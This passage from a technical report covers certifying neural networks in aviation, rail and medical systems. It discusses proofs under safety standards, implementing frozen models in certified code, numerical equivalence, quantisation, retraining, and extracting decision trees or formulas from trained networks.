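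A more promising approach replaces the pixels with a few meaningful quantities. Researchers train a second network to generate pictures from, for example, an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway and two numbers that represent the surroundings. They connect this generator to the network that steers by the pictures, so the verifier has to handle only four inputs. Nine verifiers resolved all 60 questions about one such taxiing system. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at dusk. Somebody still has to show by other means that the generated pictures represent the real ones.

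This difficulty mostly disappears for networks with a few physical inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of speed, distance and angle, and the benchmark on safety certificates covers every state its controllers are meant to handle.

### What credit a standard gives a proof

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a methodology for assessing robustness using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems (ISO/IEC, 2023). Under the draft text, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2022), engineers define a model that captures all possible behaviour of the system, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

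The draft distinguishes stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, from sensitivity, the extent to which it varies. Both matter, because a network that output full braking for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. The standard covers how to select, apply and manage the methods, so a project still needs its functional safety standard to judge how much a proof counts as evidence.

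In rail, CENELEC lists formal proof among its recommended techniques for software components, and a developer could reasonably cite a proof about a neural network under that entry. The proof would partly answer CENELEC's objection that nobody can verify trained software, and could rule out sudden changes of output within the range it covers. The developer would still have to justify the use of machine learning in writing, because the proof could not show that the training data were representative or that the requirement was right.

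Aviation has gone further. In April 2023 EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using formal methods to meet learning-assurance objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. It presents formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key objectives (Collins Aerospace, 2023), using the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. Collins also contributed networks for this task to the competition, and in 2026 seven verifiers answered all the questions about them.

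EASA chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases in a later research project, and the agency is using the findings in its rulemaking on AI. Until those rules are final, an applicant has to agree with the authority case by case on what a proof can replace.

A fair rule would let a proof replace the tests of one requirement over the range the proof covers. For the braking network, an assessor could accept the two-case proof instead of testing the formula with v ≥ 0.8 and d ≤ 0.2. The proof doesn't cover the negative braking demand at v = 1 and d = 0.6, which is outside that range.

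## Implementing the frozen model in certified software and retraining it

A proof about the braking network concerns a formula, but the train runs a program on a particular processor, so someone has to write that program and show that it computes the formula. Much of this is ordinary software engineering. An obvious arrangement is for data scientists to train and freeze the model, then hand it over as a finished design for software engineers to implement under the existing rules for safety software.

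*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes how to do this under DO-178C, the airborne software standard. DO-178C separates high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. A trained network consists of simple arithmetic, so it can serve as the low-level requirements, while the high-level requirements remain ordinary text. Engineers who work under DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, already derive code from a diagram of a controller in a similar way.

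This makes the code traceable to the model, but not the model to the requirements above it. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the second lowest of its five levels, so a developer can comply at that level without tracing the model to its requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every objective that applies at Level D. They are probably right, but only because the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply there. Those objectives do apply at Level C, where the model still isn't traceable to the requirements above it.

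### Describing the model without ambiguity

In aviation, this division of work is drawn as a W, or two Vs side by side, as in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021). The first V ends with a trained model that data scientists have verified on their own computers. The second covers implementing the model on the target platform and verifying it there. The draft ED-324/ARP6983 has the same shape, and its second V relies heavily on DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

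The machine learning model description is the document that connects the two Vs. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that this description must define every operation in the model and how the operations fit together, and that the program on the target must preserve that meaning. The description leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the step size. A team can divide it into several item descriptions, each for one piece of software or hardware, as *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) shows for an interim version of the standard.

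Developers export this description from the training software, because a network with millions of weights is too large to describe by hand. The most common format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which represents a model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose connections carry arrays of numbers. ONNX had 193 types of operation in 2025, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). The braking network needs only three nodes: one multiplies and adds to form both hidden sums, one applies ReLU, and one multiplies and adds to form the output. An alternative, NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), stores the graph as readable text and the weights in separate files.

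ONNX does not fully specify how a program must compute a model's output. For example, a node for multiplying matrices fixes which products the program must add up but not the order of the additions, which can change the result. Jenn's *W03.3 SONNX* discusses such limitations for certification and the need for a safety-related profile. A working group that includes Airbus, Thales and several research institutes was still developing this profile, SONNX, in 2026. According to *Dependable AI*, by Critical Software, one of the participants, the researchers specify each operation twice, once as mathematics and once in a form close to code, and prove that the second matches the first. They can then extract C code that other developers can use as a reference when they test faster implementations.

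### From the description to a program

The program for the braking network needs three lines of C, one for each formula:

```
h1 = fmaxf(0.0f, w[0]*v + w[1]*d + w[2]);
h2 = fmaxf(0.0f, w[3]*v + w[4]*d + w[5]);
y  = w[6]*h1 + w[7]*h2 + w[8];
```

The nine weights are in a separate array, w, with the values 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0. A reviewer can match each line of the code to the description in a minute. The code contains none of the values set by training, so it stays the same when the weights change.

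A project at Airbus Helicopters and the French research institute ONERA follows these steps for a larger network. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up cautious figures for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) use a network to estimate the weight during take-off from 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. They assume the function needs Level C.

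The usual design for this type of network uses an exponential function, which is slow to compute, and ReLU, which has no upper limit, so intermediate results could exceed the range of numbers the computer can represent. The engineers replaced both with a clamp, which returns the nearest permitted value when its input is out of range. A change like this should come before the final training, because weights that suit one function may not suit another.

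They built the model in Scade, a modelling tool that generates C code, and measured its running time against a limit of 1 millisecond on two targets with different processors and compilers. Such limits are easier to establish for a network than for many programs, because a network's loops run the same number of times whatever the input. They are harder to establish on graphics processors, because these do many things in parallel. Dmitriev and colleagues call such multi-core hardware a certification challenge in itself.

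The program must also scale its inputs exactly as the training software did. The helicopter project converts each measurement P to a number between 0 and 1:

$$P' = \frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

If the altitude range is 0 to 6,000 metres, an altitude of 3,000 metres scales to 0.5. If the implementer mistyped the upper limit as 5,000, it would scale to 0.6, and the network would return the wrong weight even if its code had no errors.

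### Why the same formula gives different results

Single-precision numbers have 24 binary digits, which is about seven decimal digits. Around 10⁸, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

$$(10^8+1)-10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8-10^8)+1 = 1.$$

A compiler that reorders a sum can therefore change its value. C compilers normally keep the written order, but developers often choose options that allow reordering for speed. Training software also divides long sums among many processor cores, so the training computer and the flight computer may add the same products in different orders.

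Some processors can also multiply and add in one step (a fused multiply-add), which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61. The exact product is 5.6088. With separate steps, the computer rounds this to 5.61 and gets 0. The fused step gives −0.0012. The compiler usually decides which method the program uses. It also decides when to move an intermediate result from a processor register to memory, which rounds the result again on some processors.

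These differences are usually tiny, but they can change a classifier's answer when its two highest scores are almost equal.

Valot and colleagues set out four levels at which a description can deal with this.

| Level | What the description fixes | A question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function | Is h₁ equal to max(0, v − d)? |
| SL1 | The number formats and what happens outside their range | What is 127 + 1 in an 8-bit integer? |
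| SL2 | The order of the elementary operations and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | Which of the three numbers does the program add first? |
| SL3 | The use of registers, arithmetic units and rounding rules | Does the processor fuse a multiplication with an addition? |

At SL3, the program's output matches the trained model's bit for bit, as the helicopter project requires. This makes checking simple, because any difference is a fault, but an exact match can take a lot of work to achieve. Engineers may have to reconstruct how one version of the training software does its arithmetic, and the next version may do it differently.

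### An error budget instead of identical bits

A developer can also allow a small difference and show that it does no harm. Let y be the correct answer, ŷ₁ the trained model's output and ŷ₂ the program's output. Then

$$|\hat y_2-y| \;\le\; |\hat y_2-\hat y_1| + |\hat y_1-y|.$$

The program's average error on the test data is at most the model's average error plus the largest difference between their outputs. If the requirement permits an average error of 0.05 and the trained model achieves 0.04, the program can differ from the model by up to 0.01 on every test input and still meet the requirement.

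Valot and colleagues derive such budgets for most common measures of error, but an assessor should check the formulas before using them. Their budget for the mean squared error uses the model's bias, which is the average of its errors, signs included. Suppose the correct answer is 0 in two tests and the model returns 1 and −1. Its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If a program returns 1.1 and −1.1 instead, each output differs from the model's by 0.1. The formula then allows the mean squared error to increase by 0.01, but it actually increases by 0.21. Replacing the bias with the average size of the errors corrects the formula.

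These budgets apply to the test data. A proved property must hold for every input in its range, so on those inputs the program's output may never differ from the model's by more than the proof's margin, which is 0.1 for the braking requirement.

### Quantisation

Developers often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. This quantisation changes the model much more than ordinary rounding does. An 8-bit integer can be any whole number from −128 to 127. If each unit stands for 0.01, a weight of 1.007 becomes 101, which represents 1.01, and a weight of 1.004 becomes 100, the same as a weight of 1.

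For a small network, an engineer can calculate by hand a limit on how much rounding the weights changes the output. In a network with the same shape as the braking network and similar but less round weights, rounding to the nearest 0.01 changes each weight by at most 0.005. Each hidden sum has three weights and inputs no larger than 1, so it changes by at most 0.015. The changes in the two hidden sums together add up to about 0.03 to the output, and rounding the three output weights adds about 0.01, for a total of about 0.04. A margin of 0.1 would cover this. In deep networks, such limits grow from layer to layer and soon become too large to be useful, so developers tend to measure the difference on test data.

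Overflow is more dangerous than lost digits. On this scale, 127 stands for 1.27. If a program adds one more unit and the integer wraps around, the result is −128, which stands for −1.28 instead of 1.28. The program can avoid this by stopping at 127 or by using larger integers for sums, and the description has to specify which. Valot and colleagues report that models with reduced precision can still satisfy the same properties as the original. Alternatively, developers can treat the quantised model as the model and run the tests and proofs on it, which removes the need to compare it with the original.

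### Are weights configuration data?

Safety standards have long had rules for data that change what a program does without changing its code. If weights count as such data, a team can retrain the network without revising the code's documents.

DO-178C's term for these data is "parameter data items". The helicopter project stores its weights this way, and Valot and colleagues design the program to meet two of the conditions. The code must cope with any data file with the specified structure and attributes, and the project's documents must allow engineers to manage the data separately. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this approach because of a further condition, which requires someone to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks that people can't understand.

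In cars, ISO 26262 has rules for calibration data, such as an engine's characteristic map, which engineers can set after building the software. The developer specifies the permitted values and known dependencies, and protects the data against unintended changes. In rail, clause 8 of EN 50716 covers application data, and CENELEC gives the example of the time before a train door closes.

If a door delay of 3 seconds is mistakenly entered as 30, a reviewer can catch the error by checking the door's specification. But if w[0] in the braking program changes from 1 to −1, the new value is plausible, since three other weights are also −1, and the file still has the right length and format. The first line now computes max(0, −v − d), which is always zero, so the demand never rises above zero and the train never brakes. Only a check of the whole set of weights would reveal the error.

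Clause 8 also contains a note that may exclude weights from application data. The note distinguishes application data from application software, which determines how the system should respond to its inputs and must meet the full software requirements. A network's weights determine how it responds to its inputs, so an assessor could reasonably refuse to treat them as data.

Another provision lets developers replace the checks on application data with verification and validation of the tools that produce the data. This works for a tool that copies weights from an ONNX file into a C array, because there is one correct result. It is less helpful for the training program, which has no single correct result and can work exactly as designed but still produce a network that fails.

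Whether the DO-178C condition is impossible therefore depends on the network. An engineer can describe everything the braking network does with four formulas, one for each combination of its two ReLUs:

| | v + d ≤ 1 | v + d ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| v ≥ d | y = v − d | y = 1 − 2d |
| v ≤ d | y = 0 | y = 1 − v − d |

Proofs of properties over whole ranges of inputs could go some way towards meeting the condition for networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, but Dmitriev and colleagues are right about networks that take images as input.

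The rules for storing and identifying data suit sets of weights of any size. CENELEC requires the software to identify its own version and any configuration data after loading, and requires measures against errors in storage and transfer. For example, flipping the sign bit of w[0] would change it from 1 to −1, and an error-detecting code stored with the weights would catch this. The code confirms that the train has the weights the developer released, but it doesn't test whether those weights are good.

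The same limit applies to the whole implementation, because correct code reproduces the model's errors. The three lines of C above return −0.2 for v = 1 and d = 0.6 because the frozen network does, and bit-for-bit equivalence guarantees that they always will. In the helicopter project, the main requirement is an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. A model that is 2% off in 95 take-offs out of 100 and 20% off in the other five meets this requirement, with an average error of 2.9%. Correct code would reproduce those five large errors too, and a terrain warning might depend on one of them.

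### Two exercises with a runway sign reader

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried their Level D process on a network that finds airport signs in camera pictures. In this version, it only reads the signs out to the pilot, who can still see them. The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs.

The team used a flight simulator to create 500 pictures at four airports and kept 30% for testing. They added about 50 real pictures from videos of taxiing aircraft. The network detected over 99% of the signs in the combined test pictures, and the team judged that it could meet all the Level D objectives.

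The exercise was narrower than a full certification. The team ran the network on a PC and never put it on aircraft hardware or connected a camera, arguing that these steps are the same as for any software. That is mostly true, except for the problems of numerical equivalence described above. Even with no errors, fifty real pictures would support only a claim that the network misses fewer than about 6% of signs, at 95% confidence. The simulated test pictures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they influenced the network's training. The team examined the network's failures on them, made corrections and retrained it until it passed.

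In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues extend the exercise to Level C, where the system may brake the aircraft automatically. They add a second network with a different design, which another person trained on pictures from another simulator. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes around it overlap too little. They then analyse 23 additional objectives.

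| Result | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 |
| Tested on the model only, without code on the target | 4 |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 5 |

The last group includes the hardest objectives, such as tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and measuring how well the tests cover the code. The two networks meet neither of these. The argument is that an error in one network matters less if the other catches it. This is sensible as long as they rarely make the same error, and the developer would have to measure how often they do.

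The monitor's threshold needs more support as well. The team measured overlap as the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. That availability target gives little indication of how many errors get through. The published overlap statistics also contain a mistake. They give a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

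Other researchers have continued at the lower criticality levels. For example, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) builds on this work and again deals with Level D. ED-324 and EASA's guidance do not yet cover levels more critical than Level C either.

### What survives retraining

The developer will eventually want to retrain the model, perhaps because new data are available or monitoring shows that conditions have changed. In ordinary maintenance, an engineer works out which functions a change affects and retests those. Retraining usually changes every weight, so the whole model needs verifying again.

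Much of the other evidence remains useful if the structure of the network stays the same.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Valid if the use and operating domain are the same |
| Code reviews, static analysis and code coverage | Valid, because the code is the same |
| Execution time | Usually valid, but worth confirming with a few measurements |
| Proof that sums cannot overflow | Valid if it covers all weights within a stated limit |
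| Equivalence of program and model | Valid if it follows from the order of operations; otherwise the developer must compare outputs again |
| Proofs of the model's properties | Lapse, but the verifier can check the same properties again |
| Test results and failure-free hours | Lapse |

Limits on individual weights are useful in the overflow proof. If a sum has 20 inputs between −1 and 1 and every weight lies between −4 and 4, the sum must lie between −80 and 80. The program can check the weight limits when it loads a new file, and the proof then holds for any retrained weights that pass.

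Valot and colleagues are therefore right that retraining has no impact on the documents for the code. But the new weights still have to pass the performance tests, which are the larger part of the work for most networks.

A retrained model can be more accurate on average and still fail tests that the old model passed, so comparing averages is not enough. If the old model was right in 960 of 1,000 tests and the new one is right in 970, the new one may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20. The team should look at those 20 individually, because one of them could be a failure to detect a person on the track. Reusing the same tests is also risky. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team trains 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Some test data should therefore be withheld from the developers until they have chosen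 the final model.

Under EN 50716, the supplier must decide before starting work whether a change is major or minor, record the reasons and submit them to the validator. From SIL 1 upwards, the assessor also evaluates the decision. The supplier would find it hard to defend calling new weights a minor change just because the file is the same size. CENELEC also requires a way to return to the previous release, so the supplier must keep the old weights and the software that works with them. The team will also need the training data to reproduce or investigate a release. For the Level C sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues used DVC, a tool that stores large files on a server and keeps a small text record of each version under ordinary version control.

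Medical-device law in the United States lets a manufacturer get changes to a device authorised in advance. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria in the plan, the manufacturer should not release it.

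Clause 8 of EN 50716 has a partial counterpart to the medical scheme, a preparation plan that a supplier can reuse for a whole class of installations. But the supplier must verify and validate how each installation follows the plan, and software at SIL 1 or above must be assessed as before. A railway could still adopt the most useful part of the medical scheme by fixing the permitted changes, the test data and the pass marks before anyone sees the new model's results.

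## Replacing the network with extracted rules, trees or formulas

Developers can discard the network after training and run a simpler surrogate, such as a decision tree or a formula, that reproduces what the network does. The surrogate has to be simple enough for people to review and good enough for the job, and these two aims often conflict.

### Learned numbers in a familiar formula

In the easiest case, engineers already know the formula, and training only has to supply the numbers in it. Many industrial controllers are PID controllers (proportional, integral, derivative). They compare a measurement with its target and calculate a command u from the error e:

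$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \sum e + K_D\,\Delta e$$

Here Σe is the sum of recent errors, and Δe is the change in the error since the last reading. The three gains K set how strongly the controller reacts to e, Σe and Δe. If K_P is 0.05 and a train is 4 km/h below its target speed, the first term demands 20% of full power. Engineers have traditionally tuned the gains by watching how the system responds, so, as *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, PID controllers are generally designed for people to understand.

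Setting the gains well is hard, and learning can help. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and reward instead of from labelled examples. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) treats the PID formula as a very small neural network whose weights are the gains. Training starts from gains that an engineer picked by hand and improves them after each trial. The engineer then copies the few trained gains into a conventional controller.

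*Autotuning PID control using Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm, where the best values of K_P were around 800 to 900 for the shoulder joint and 900 to 1,000 for the elbow. K_I did not settle as clearly. A reviewer can question each of these numbers separately and use ordinary control theory to check that the arm is stable with them. A reviewer can also question a learned threshold, such as the 0.8 in the hand-written braking rule.

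Extracting rules, trees or a formula works only if the network is then removed from the running system. In *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), the network stays connected to the PID controller and keeps supplying new gains. The controller still uses the familiar formula, but the reviewer has to consider every set of gains the network might choose. Even if the system is stable with each set, switching between them can make it unstable.

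### The braking network as four rules

The braking network doesn't have a familiar formula, but it is small enough to extract exactly. For any input, each ReLU either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and the list of which ReLUs do which is the activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, only multiplication and addition remain, so the output is a linear formula. The network's four formulas, one for each pattern, translate directly into a program:

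```
if   v <= d and v + d <= 1:  y = 0
elif v >  d and v + d <= 1:  y = v - d
elif v >  d:                 y = 1 - 2*d
else:                        y = 1 - v - d
```

Apart from rounding, this program computes the same result as the network, but a reviewer can now see the faults. The program reaches the last line only when v + d exceeds 1, so the result there is always negative. The third line gives a negative result when d exceeds 0.5. The braking demand is therefore negative whenever d exceeds 0.5 and v + d exceeds 1. Full neuron coverage missed this fault, but branch coverage of the new program would find it, because every test that reaches the last line returns a negative number.

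The third line doesn't contain the speed, so at d = 0.35 the demand is 0.3 both at v = 0.7 and at v = 1. A faster train needs more distance to stop, so a reviewer would also want to know which requirement justifies treating the two speeds alike, a question nobody had asked about the network.

Developers can now correct one rule without changing the others. They could replace negative results with zero, but a train at full speed with d = 0.6 would then not brake, so someone has to decide what the rule should be. The corrected program no longer matches the network, but that doesn't matter because only the program will run on the train.

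### Why exact extraction fails for larger networks

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without internal loops) is exactly equivalent to a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Several algorithms construct such trees. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives one for controllers that choose among fixed actions, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives one for networks trained by reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives another, which groups inputs that activate the same units.

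The difficulty is the size of the tree, which may need a leaf for each of the 2ⁿ possible activation patterns of n ReLUs, or more than a billion leaves for thirty ReLUs. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, take advantage of this in training, using M neurons to encode a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. But a reviewer can be left with an enormous program to check, even when the original network is compact.

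Many patterns never occur because the number of inputs also limits how many are possible. With two inputs, each ReLU in a single layer switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. That gives four pieces for the braking network and about 45,000 for 300 ReLUs. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the limit for a single layer of 300 ReLUs is about 20 billion, and arranging them in several layers can raise it.

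Developers can't expect to find out quickly, in advance, whether their network has a short exact program. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with at least two hidden layers has more than K linear pieces, even when K is 1.

The conditions also become longer. Each condition in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold, but exact extraction produces oblique trees, whose conditions add up several inputs, as in v + d ≤ 1. The helicopter weight estimator has 350 inputs, so each condition could have 350 terms. Exact extraction therefore seems practical only for networks with very few inputs and perhaps a few dozen ReLUs.

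### Trees that approximate a classifier

For larger networks, the surrogate has to be an approximation, so developers need to know its fidelity, which is how closely it agrees with the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measure fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the surrogate and the network put in the same class. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle that can label any example on request.

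1. The network labels all the training examples, and the tree starts as a single leaf.
2. TREPAN chooses the leaf where a split could improve fidelity most. It multiplies the share of examples that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It generates new examples that satisfy the conditions leading to that leaf and has the network label them, until at least 1,000 examples are available.
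4. It splits the leaf with the condition that best separates the classes. The condition can be of the form "at least two of these three: high speed, short distance, wet rails".
5. It stops splitting a leaf once it is confident that the network puts almost everything there in one class. The whole tree can have at most 15 splits.

The third step is the main advantage over learning a tree directly from data, where the lower branches often depend on few examples. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree-learning program.

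| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits in TREPAN's tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These trees are short enough to read, although Craven and Shavlik did not prove any properties of them. Fidelity is an awkward measure of their quality. In the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of examples but was only 3 percentage points less accurate. Since the task has two classes, the tree must have been right in about 40% of the disagreements.

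High fidelity can also hide dangerous errors. Suppose a developer only needs to know when the braking network demands at least 0.5, and extracts this rule:

`if v >= 0.75 and d <= 0.25: brake hard`

If all combinations of v and d are equally likely, the rule matches the network in 96.9% of cases. But the network brakes hard in only 9.4% of cases, and the rule misses a third of those. For example, at v = 0.7 and d = 0.1, the network outputs 0.6 but the rule does nothing.

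TREPAN may not correct a gap like this if few examples fall into it. A leaf with 40% of the examples and 10% disagreement scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf with 5% of the examples and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

The rule satisfies the written requirement, which covers only speeds of at least 0.8 and distances of at most 0.2. Measuring fidelity therefore can't replace checking the surrogate against its requirements. It can still help find cases like v = 0.7 and d = 0.1, where the rule and the network disagree, which may mean the requirement is too narrow.

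### Trees that control a system

Extracting a controller is harder because each action affects the next input. If the tree learns only from situations the network encountered, one mistake can lead it into a situation it hasn't learned to handle. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this problem with an algorithm called VIPER.

VIPER first trains a tree on situations from the network's own runs. It then runs the tree, records the situations that the tree reaches, and asks the network what it would have done in each. It adds these answers to the data, trains a new tree and repeats the process, 80 times in one experiment. Finally, it keeps the tree that performs best. An earlier method called DAGGER already worked in this way. VIPER also gives each situation s a weight according to how much the choice of action matters there:

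$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from situation s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. If the network's choice leads to a reward of 100 and the worst choice to 0, the weight is 100. If the worst choice still leads to 99, the weight is 1, and the situation is 100 times less likely to appear in the tree's training data. This weighting helps keep the tree small. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score in the video game Pong, while DAGGER needed 7,967.

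Bastani and colleagues measure success by reward instead of fidelity, which makes sense for a controller because two different actions can be equally good.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's reward | Tree's reward | What they proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 | Small input changes don't alter the action in five sampled situations |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 | After a correction, the paddle never misses the ball |
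| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | Nothing |

In a simplified version of Pong, the extracted tree played perfectly in trials, but a solver found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball if the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in this case, so the extraction had introduced the fault.

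Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample, found the region where the tree took a poor action, and added one condition at the top to correct it. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected controller never loses. They note that they cannot tell whether the network has other counterexamples of its own.

The pole-balancing proof is narrower because it uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only starting positions close to upright. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the pole settles upright, but neither the network nor the extracted tree had this property, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They obtained a stable tree by training it to imitate a conventional optimal controller instead of the network. If the training reward omits something that matters for safety, the surrogate will probably omit it too.

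Trees were also much faster to verify. Checking the tree in one Pong situation took less than three seconds. On a network for the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four situations and timed out after an hour on a fifth. This advantage must be smaller now that verifiers are much better, at least for small networks.

### Programs with a prescribed shape

Engineers can also decide in advance what kind of program they want. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a sketch, a template that fixes the program's general form. A search then looks for a program of that form that imitates a trained network, again using situations that the program itself gets into. For a car in the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. One program for the accelerator, slightly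 rearranged, is:

```
target = 0.44 if abs(offset) < 0.001 else 0.40
accel  = 3.97*(target - rpm) + 0.01*recent_errors
         + 48.79*(previous_rpm - rpm)
```

Here `offset` is the car's distance from the centre of the track, `rpm` is the engine speed, and `recent_errors` is the sum of the last five values of `target - rpm`. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. Engineers will recognise a PID controller that aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. They may doubt that such a fine distinction is useful. On the easier of two tracks, a program without conditions took 61.60 seconds per lap, and one that could use them took 61.56 seconds.

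The programs were slower than the network, which needed 54 seconds on the easier track. On the harder track, it took 1 minute 50 seconds and the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds. Verma and colleagues proved limits on the commands and showed that, when the engine speed has barely changed, consecutive accelerator commands differ by less than 0.49. They concede that the limits on the commands are not very useful in this simulator, which already restricts commands to a fixed range. None of these properties guarantees that the car stays on the track.

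The programs completed four tracks that they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, rather than because programs cope better with unfamiliar conditions. They halved the weight of forward speed in the reward and trained new networks.

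Thirteen of 30 networks learned to complete the first track, and about 70% to 75% of those also completed each of the two new tracks. Only four of 15 learned to complete the harder track, but all four then completed both new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar result in grid puzzles: in four of five tasks, simple networks worked on much larger grids when given only the few facts that the programs used.

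Rajabpour and colleagues therefore attribute much of the difference to caution and a small set of inputs, which developers can also give to a network. However, more than half of the cautious networks never learned the track, and a program is still easier to inspect.

Part of the speed lost in extraction may come from networks behaving in ways no short program can express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tries to avoid this with an algorithm, PROPEL, that trains the network so that it never moves too far from what a program in the chosen language can do. The paper tests PROPEL in TORCS with 25 random starts.

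### Formulas from parts of a network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data by combining constants with operations such as addition, division and powers. The search becomes exponentially harder as the number of variables grows, so *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses a network to divide the problem into smaller parts.

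Suppose the unknown relationship has two parts, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both together means trying 10¹⁸ combinations. If a trained network already has one component for each part, the search can fit a formula to each component separately, which means trying only two billion candidates.

The method has four steps.

1. Developers build a network whose structure suits the problem. For interacting particles, one component computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another combines the messages that each particle receives.
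2. They train the network and penalise complicated messages.
3. Symbolic regression fits a formula to the inputs and outputs of each component.
4. The formulas replace the components, and developers fit the constants again to the original data.

Cranmer and colleagues first tried this on simulated particles with known forces. They recovered many of the laws, including an inverse-square force, but report that the method does not always succeed. The penalty on messages makes a large difference. For springs in two dimensions, the true forces explained only 3% of the variation in an ordinary network's messages, but all of it when the network was trained with the penalty.

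They then tried a problem for which nobody knew the formula, predicting how dense a clump of dark matter is in a simulated universe. The extracted formula has seven constants and an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In a further test, they removed the densest fifth of the clumps from the training data.

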